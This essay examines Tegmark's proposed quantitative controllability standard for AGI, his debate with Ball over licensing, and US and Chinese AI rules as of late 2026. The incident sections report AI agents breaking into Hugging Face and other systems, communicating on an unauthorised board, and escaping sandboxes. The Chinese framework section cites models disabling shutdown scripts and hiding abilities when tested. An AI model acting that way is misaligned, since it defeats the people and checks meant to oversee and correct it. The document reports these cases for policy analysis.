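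Tegmark replied that he had deliberately defined the term that way. AI without a quantitative guarantee of controllability would fail the standard, and the company would have to supply the guarantee. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, since a regulator can require a property without knowing in advance which products have it. But it leaves open whether anything useful would pass. Another reader thought that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would pass easily because it works in a very narrow domain. Nobody knows how much risk to expect from the general assistants that people want to run their daily lives, so for them the question remains open. A narrower definition would be easier to check. One reader took tool AI to mean a program that answers a question from the data it has, seeks no more data, and then shuts down. That definition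 would exclude much of what companies want to sell.

Controllable AI could also help someone build uncontrollable AI. A reader warned that a harmless "superassistant" is "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark agreed that a reasonable standard would presumably ban fully unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones. He had already noted that governments restrict who may use plastic explosives, which are controllable but very destructive. Under such a standard, regulators would have to judge what a system would enable its users to do as well as what it might do on its own.

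The numerical guarantee is the hardest requirement to meet. A reader doubted that anyone could give a confident guarantee for o1, a model OpenAI had released the month before, which reasons at length before it answers. He thought a guarantee would be especially difficult for its successors, because developers could no longer argue that those models were too weak to do serious harm. He asked whether the West should therefore ban o1 and give up that line of research. Tegmark replied to a different part of the comment.

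He has been stricter about proof than some of his sympathisers. When one reader sketched a plan for aligning AGI, he objected that it contained "no theorems or proofs, or even quantitative risk bounds". The reader answered that formal proof can't cover everything a system might do in the world, and that several imperfect safeguards together could justify confidence. He mentioned a bet between two researchers, Ben Goldhaber and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, that will be settled in 2027, on whether anybody can use formal proof to design three locks that can't be opened illegitimately. If researchers can't yet agree on whether they can prove a lock secure, a proof for AGI is probably a long way off.

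Tegmark accepts that the standard amounts to a ban on superintelligence. He told Ball that nobody could make a safety case for it yet and that waiting 20 years "would be just fine". He doesn't say how a regulator would keep the same requirement from banning general-purpose models that are weaker than AGI and already in wide use. He could use the tiers to require a guarantee only above some level of capability, but the law would then have to define that level, which he had hoped to avoid.

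### Ball's case against licensing

Ball thinks any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems that people want. He imagines a model that solves the unsolved problems in mathematics, speeds up AI research, and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expects such a model by roughly 2030 and doesn't consider it inherently dangerous. When Tegmark said that the law only needs to define harms, Ball replied that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime.

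He argued that no regulator asks a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. The FAA asks for positive statements about the plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade. Tegmark answered that the government wants the overall failure rate and lets the company decide how to achieve it. The engine rule supports both men, because it requires predicted rates of dangerous effects from the whole engine and sets requirements for particular parts where those rates can't be predicted. Nobody has an equivalent list of parts and properties for a general AI model, so without a reliable overall figure, a regulator would have little else to require.

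Ball's main worry is political. A general model affects every industry, so he expects a democratic government to add other demands to the licence, such as that AI must not eliminate jobs. Businesses that stood to lose from AI could then use the regulator to block it. He wouldn't worry if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expects a 9–0 vote that it was not. But he thinks a panel of union representatives and other interested parties could easily reject a good model if asked whether it might do harm in some vaguer sense. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and offered to start with a single "very light requirement", a quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government. However, he believes that no developer of superintelligence could meet it.

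Ball says licensing also locks today's assumptions into law. His example is the FDA, whose trials measure average effects in large populations, even though cancers differ between patients and may need personalized treatment. The people who run the trials have an interest in keeping them. When Tegmark asked whether he wanted to close the FDA, Ball said he wanted deep reform. His objection remains, because an AI regulator could develop the same faults even if it were worth having. Ball's nightmare is that a few people control AI and most others have very little power, and he thinks licensing makes this more likely.

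Ball would rely first on liability. Companies could release new technology, but courts would make them pay for the damage if they had behaved recklessly. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability doesn't work for such cases, or even for a pandemic that cost a hundred trillion dollars, which would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most victims uncompensated. For those dangers he prefers controls at physical bottlenecks, such as having companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen. He also supported SB 53, a California law on catastrophic risks from AI, after concluding from o1 that models would soon be able to help with biological and cyber attacks. For other dangers he suggested that credible experts agree on a test, which he thought the companies would probably run even if no law required it.

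Tegmark replied that learning from accidents worked for fire and cars, but that society doesn't sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and wait to see what happens. Ball expected general standards for AI to emerge over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, Ball said "Maybe". Ball also doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that thalidomide's makers wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did.

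Tegmark has the stronger argument on liability, but Ball's warning about the scope of a licence is harder to answer. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely a takeover is, which Tegmark puts above 90% without regulation. He bases this partly on a calculation he did with three MIT graduate students, in which a plan for supervising superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Either way, Ball's alternatives would leave companies free to build AGI, so a country that adopted all of them would still not have the standard Tegmark predicts.

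### Five questions to ask of a law

A national standard that gets any of the questions below wrong would leave a legal way to build AGI. Civilian reactor licensing, the closest of Tegmark's models, does not cover the government's own projects.

| Question | What a standard that stops AGI needs | Civilian reactor licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding or voluntary? | A legal duty that no developer can opt out of | Binding |
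| Does it apply before or after release? | Approval before release | Before |
| Does it cover development? | Approval before anybody builds AGI or uses it internally | Yes, regulators approve construction |
| Does it cover the state's own projects? | The same rule for military and intelligence agencies | No |
| Can it stop a system, or only require a report? | Power to refuse approval and halt work | It can stop a reactor |

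## Has the United States adopted such standards?

In December 2026, an American company did not need permission to build AGI. Federal policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, consisted mainly of an executive order inviting companies to let the government test their models and an accord in which six companies promised to police themselves. A few states had binding laws, but these mostly required companies to disclose what they were doing.

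| Question | Executive Order 14409 | White House Accord | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding on companies? | No | No | Yes |
| Must they get approval before release? | No, but they may offer the government early access | No | No |
| Does it cover development? | Only if a developer volunteers | Yes, by promise | Partly, through disclosure |
| Does it cover the state's own projects? | No | No | No |
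| Can it stop a system? | No | No | No, it works through reports, audits and fines |

### Testing by invitation

Donald Trump nearly signed an order on frontier models in May 2026. The White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony but cancelled it after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, but it gave the government 30 days to review a model instead of 90, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

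The order told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

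The test is about hacking, so a model could go through it without anybody asking whether the developer can control the model. Even if officials found something alarming, the order would give them no power to block the release. A clause quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* rules out using the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lennett writes that some officials had earlier talked publicly about an "FDA for AI". That is almost exactly what Tegmark wants. The clause doesn't bind Congress, however, which could still pass a law requiring licences.

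The Commerce Department already had an office for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to early testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by the time of the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI's access depends on these agreements, so it can warn a company about a model but can't block its release.

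In early August the White House called the leading companies to a meeting to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rules were secret. A rulebook that China can't read gives it no reason to think American companies are holding back, or to hold back itself, though there may be good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret.

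### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its promises. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the controls work. A board committee will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

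This goes further than the executive order, because it applies during training and mentions alignment. But the companies haven't agreed on a level of risk at which they would have to stop, and a company that ignored its auditor wouldn't be breaking the law. Trump called the arrangement "morally binding" and said the companies would "self-police", as reported in Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, when models were much less powerful, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

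The Accord could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might therefore consider whether a developer had audits like these when deciding if it had been reckless. That would strengthen the liability system Ball prefers, though not for the largest disasters.

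Five days later, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. After its first meeting, Clayton said its members had agreed on "a protocol and path" for carrying out the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). They also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", which sounds closer to the control problem than anything in the June order.

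Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter also proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The force's report must cover the consequences of excessive regulation too. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, and he points to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, objected that the force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. This matters because a task force that recommends a licensing law still needs Congress to pass it.

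### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Crowell & Moring report that California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and the state's attorney general can sue. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits, starting in 2028.

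A developer could comply with all of this and still build AGI. An audit may embarrass a company or give a prosecutor evidence against it, but no state official has to approve the model first. New York came closest to a prohibition. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

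Even these laws may not last, because Congress can override state laws with a national one (preemption). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the attempts so far. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump responded that December with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

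An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to win its cases in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but that suit challenges a law on algorithmic discrimination, not rules for frontier models.

A greater threat came from the House of Representatives, where Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In July the pair introduced their FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead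 on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, as telling a panel in Washington that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and preemption now looks less likely. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. Three days later the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children. However, PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors agreed the federal government should oversee national and international risks. Under that division, the federal government would be responsible for stopping AGI.

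Preemption therefore matters less for Tegmark's prediction than for the states. Overriding the state laws would deprive the public of some useful reports and audits, but it wouldn't remove a barrier to AGI, because none of those laws creates one.

### The break-ins and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News'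 *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

These incidents support Tegmark's view that standards should cover development. The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed happened during the companies' own tests, which a rule covering only AI sales would not have reached. None of the systems was AGI, and the incidents don't show that AGI would be uncontrollable.

OpenAI was asking for binding rules even before the attack on Hugging Face. Its June proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, argues that democratic governments should make the decisions about AI safety, and it calls for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the proposal appeared in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders. In September OpenAI again called for mandatory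 national regulation. The company may well be sincere about safety, but it would also benefit from such rules. The Decoder points out that compulsory testing favours large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Laboratory employees made their own appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all said they supported a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of one. Musk's support was a change, since in May he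 had lobbied against even a voluntary testing scheme.

Asking companies to slow down is a much weaker demand than Tegmark's, because they would still intend to build AGI. Agreeing to slow down also exposes them to antitrust suits, because competitors who coordinate can look like a cartel. Plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring. A law requiring all of the companies to slow down would reduce that risk, so they have a selfish reason to want one.

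Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is weak evidence that Americans voted to stop AGI, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for the electricity and water they use. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

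### Bills that could stop a model

Of the bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the standard Tegmark has in mind. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover AGI before a company sold it, which no current American rule does.

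However, the secretary would have to show that the danger was imminent, whereas Tegmark wants the company to prove that its system is safe. A developer could go on building AGI until the government noticed the danger and decided to act. If AI improves itself as quickly as Tegmark expects, that could be too late. The secretary, as a member of the president's cabinet, might also be reluctant to stop a project that the president wanted to succeed.

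Trahan's revised version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that Obernolte hasn't accepted her changes and that she may go ahead without him. The bill could then become stronger but lose Obernolte, the Republican who gave it a chance of passing.

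Other members of Congress want a ban. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. The pause could therefore end before anyone knows how to control superintelligence, though releasing it would remain illegal.

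The bill's definition of superintelligence also illustrates Ball's objection that such laws would cover systems people want. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban would cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough, since this year's agents have broken into secured systems. If a system had to meet them all, a company could build a very dangerous one that the ban didn't cover.

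Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower bill, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees who deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal penalties. The bill might come closer to stopping AGI than a ban on releasing superintelligence would, because it targets the step that Tegmark expects to lead from AGI to superintelligence. Ted Lieu, another Democratic representative, wants companies to keep a way to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain kinds of catastrophe. That would be useful for smaller disasters, but it assumes that the company can still shut the system down.

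### The case against binding rules

Trump's main objection is that rules would help China. He postponed the May order because he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead. In September, when the heads of the AI companies asked for a slowdown, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were warning of "things that won't happen". In Tegmark's terms, the president thinks this is an ordinary arms race, so he has no self-interested reason to stop AGI.

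The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports that Trump has also urged unfettered development to outpace China and support an economy that increasingly depends on AI. It names Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Sacks as his advisers. His June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation.

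The tech industry's lobbyists are more worried about rules that differ from state to state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel as Fiefia that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. The association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The complaint about conflicting state rules is reasonable, but it supports a single national standard rather than no standard. The estimate is also little help in judging what it would cost to forbid AGI while allowing companies to sell the kinds of AI that produce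 most of that revenue.

### Trump and the new Congress

Trump's position has shifted a little since the spring. In May he refused to sign an order for voluntary testing, but in June he signed one. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that on 14 September he rejected the calls for guardrails and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". He signed the Accord two weeks later.

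Trump's remarks in November are harder to interpret, partly because news outlets quote one of them differently. Hürriyet Daily News reported that he opposed "globalist regulation" on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes the same sentence with "robust" instead of "globalist". That week he also said that he supported "moderate regulations". If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international control and could still accept rules at home, whereas "robust" would mean he was rejecting strong rules of any kind. Moderate domestic rules are compatible with both versions, but he is unlikely to have meant a ban on building AGI.

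Without his support, a ban would need an unusually large majority. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but warned that it might take time. There is some Republican interest. Republican Nathaniel Moran co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, though the caucus also wants to preserve American leadership in AI.

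The first step in Tegmark's prediction had therefore not happened by December 2026. The United States had some of what a regulator would need, including an office that tests models and state laws that require companies to report accidents. But no federal law required developers to prove that a system is safe, and no official had the power to refuse permission. The FRONTIER Act would add an emergency brake if it passed, but a company could still start building AGI without a licence.

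Tegmark expects the United States to act once its national security officials see superintelligence as a threat, so his forecast doesn't depend on Trump's present opinion. The choice of Clayton slightly supports that view, because it puts the head of American intelligence in charge of AI policy. So far, though, Clayton has spoken mainly about carrying out a voluntary accord. His report, due in early 2027, should show whether he also wants the power to stop a company.

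## Has China adopted such standards?

Chinese companies, unlike American ones, have to register and test an AI model before they offer it to the public. The Chinese government therefore already has the power over releases that Trump's June order ruled out for the US government. But the requirement applies only to companies that serve the public. As of December 2026, no Chinese law stopped a company from building AGI in its own data centres, or required it to show beforehand that it could control the result.

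### How the rules work

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices what people say online. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how Chinese regulators combine compulsory registration and testing with technical standards, which experts from companies, universities and government write together. The early rules protected Beijing's existing controls on information. Regulators later used the same tools to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and put safeguards on agents. Sheehan thinks they did this without dramatically slowing innovation, which is some evidence against Trump's fear that regulation would make America lose its lead.

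China's central regulation is the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that it applies when a company provides a service to the public in mainland China. Companies must complete some security assessments and filings before launch, and they have continuing duties to moderate content and protect users afterwards. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, so the rules cover some of the development process. If a laboratory uses a model only internally, there is no public service for regulators to inspect.

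| Measure | Issued by | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) | CAC and other agencies | Yes | Content, data and users' rights |
| Three standards on generative AI security (2025) | Standardization Administration of China | Recommended | Content and data |
| Labelling rules (2025) | CAC and other agencies | Yes | Passing off generated content as real |
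| Rules on human-like services (July 2026) | CAC and other ministries | Yes | Children and emotional attachment |
| Policy on agents (May 2026) | CAC, economic planner and industry ministry | Policy, with a mandatory standard in drafting | Security and human oversight |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | TC260, a national standards committee | No | All risks, including loss of control |
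| Export controls (October 2026) | Commerce and science ministries | Draft, but registration is already compulsory | Valuable or dangerous technology leaving China |

The CAC enforces the rules on public services, and the Commerce Ministry handles the export controls. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised several apps this year for breaking the labelling rules, including Jianying and Jimeng AI. Both belong to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, so the CAC is willing to act against one of China's biggest AI companies, at least over missing labels.

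Most of the binding rules have little to do with catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the 2025 standards identify 31 security risks in five categories, the first of which is violation of "core socialist values". The new rules on human-like services require parental consent for users under 14 and forbid companies from offering virtual partners to minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A company could follow all of these rules and still build AGI.

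The policy on agents deals more directly with the control problem. Under it, developers should get better at noticing, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the first in the world.

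How much the standard would do about loss of control depends on what goes into it. TC260's list of security risks for agents includes stolen credentials, hijacked tools, corrupted memory, and agents that misunderstand their task. A standard built on that list would mostly protect agents from hackers, and would do less to protect people from an agent that works as its developer built it but won't stop.

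### How loss of control entered the official documents

TC260 first described a loss-of-control scenario in 2024, in the original version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

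The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), now describes some of these dangers as present rather than future. It cites reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts so they could finish a task, others hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and some broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 also writes that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

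The committee's response is much milder than its description of the danger. The committee calls promoting innovation the "first priority", asks regulators to be tolerant of research, and wants "sandboxes" (supervised trials) that leave room for mistakes with new technology. On catastrophic risk, it proposes studying norms that everybody could agree on. It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they could cut off the supply of chips. Zhao points out that the framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but this is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to enter a laboratory.

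Earlier documents had the same weakness. The 2025 framework warned that criminals could use open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) to train malicious ones. It proposed strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread, a remedy the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying. China also added a clause on AI when it amended its Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says the clause created no new legal requirements. Concordia AI also found only a brief reference to frontier risks in a standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies.

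Chinese research institutes have gone further than the regulators. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia under which developers test for extreme dangers before release. Concordia also tests frontier models itself. Headlines from May and August 2026 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report that safety against loss of control had stagnated and that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. But Concordia is a research group and can't stop anyone from releasing a model that crosses its threshold.

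### A list of dangerous capabilities, for exports

China's most specific official list of dangerous AI capabilities is in a draft of export controls. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at cyberattacks, escaping from sandboxes and copying itself. Frontier models would need an export licence if they had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress also uses the 10²⁶ figure.

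The Commerce Ministry said that the export controls would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But a company could still build a model that copies itself and escapes from sandboxes, as long as it kept the model in China. The controls therefore fit a worry about who has the technology better than a worry that nobody could control it, because a model that can escape from its sandbox could probably also spread outside China.

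The draft could still help a future regulator. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, which no earlier revision of the export list had required. The government will therefore learn more about who owns the largest models, but only when a company wants to export one.

The following table applies the same five questions as before.

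| Question | Rules on public AI services | Framework 3.0 | Draft export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding on companies? | Yes | No | Only the duty to register exports |
| Must they get approval before release? | They must register and test | No | Only before export |
| Does it cover development? | Partly, through training data and algorithms | Yes, as advice | No |
| Does it cover the state's own projects? | Not if they stay internal | It creates no duties | Only if someone exports them |
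| Can it stop a system? | It can keep a service off the market | No | It could stop an export |

For public AI services, China comes closer than the United States to having the FDA-style AI regulator Tegmark proposes. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its headline, which compares a future Chinese model to Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model. The release gate does exist, but it applies only after a company has built the model.

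### Would the Party let a company lose control?

If Tegmark is right that the Communist Party would never let a company threaten its power, the gap in the written rules matters less, because officials could step in informally before a company became a threat.

Senior Chinese officials have publicly expressed concern about the risks of AI. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and he repeated the idea at the White House on 24 September, as reported in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), said on 1 September that frontier models escaping from sandboxes and attacking real systems warranted particular vigilance. In January 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained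 competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

None of them proposed to stop anyone from building AGI. A government can insist that AI stay under human control and also believe that it will. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards and state oversight can contain. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, accepts that people could lose control of AGI but gives the problem medium-to-low priority. In the simple model of the race, these officials would have a low estimate of *p*, the chance of losing control, so their wish to stay in power would give them little reason to stop.

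Some Chinese scientists are more worried. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, both backed the 2025 statement against superintelligence that Tegmark debated with Ball. They also spoke by video at Senator Sanders's panel, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng said nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, or a practical way to do it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the founding of China's AI safety association as a victory for experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, so people like Zeng have some influence.

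But neither man described a rule like Tegmark's. Zeng said he wasn't against powerful AI, and he thinks a superintelligence could turn out to be "super altruistic". He also argued that it may never be possible to prove an AI completely safe, because of the limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found in mathematics. He would therefore make it as safe as possible before moving up to the next level. A regulator who wanted to approve a system could more easily call it "as safe as possible" than show that it meets the numerical limit on risk that Tegmark asks for.

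Xue described China's method as "agile governance", in which officials act quickly, accept that a rule will have gaps and fix them later. They work with companies instead of treating them as adversaries, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. This is a sensible way to regulate labels or companion chatbots, but if Tegmark is right about the danger of AGI, there may be no chance to fix a rule on AGI later.

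The best evidence against Tegmark's view of the Party is the Party's support for open-weight models. Once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor the Party can take them back. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. In August 2026, researchers reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Two months later, the draft export controls still included streamlined procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now based on Chinese models, which makes openness a source of international influence.

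The Party presumably allows this because it doesn't see today's models as a threat to it, but it could change its mind. Concordia's September and October headlines already show small signs of caution, such as a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and limits on Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks a major security incident could reverse the policy on open models. Judging by how China handled COVID-19, she expects it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. Beijing might then restrict its companies, as Tegmark predicts, but do so in secret, which wouldn't reassure Washington.

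### The answer to "pace the frontier"

China's clearest statement on slowing down came on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily described the American executives' appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. TC260 published its warning about recursive self-improvement the same day.

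These reactions are less contradictory than they look. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No Chinese government would likely welcome that, however worried it was about AI. The next day, Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Schaefer thinks Beijing takes the risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

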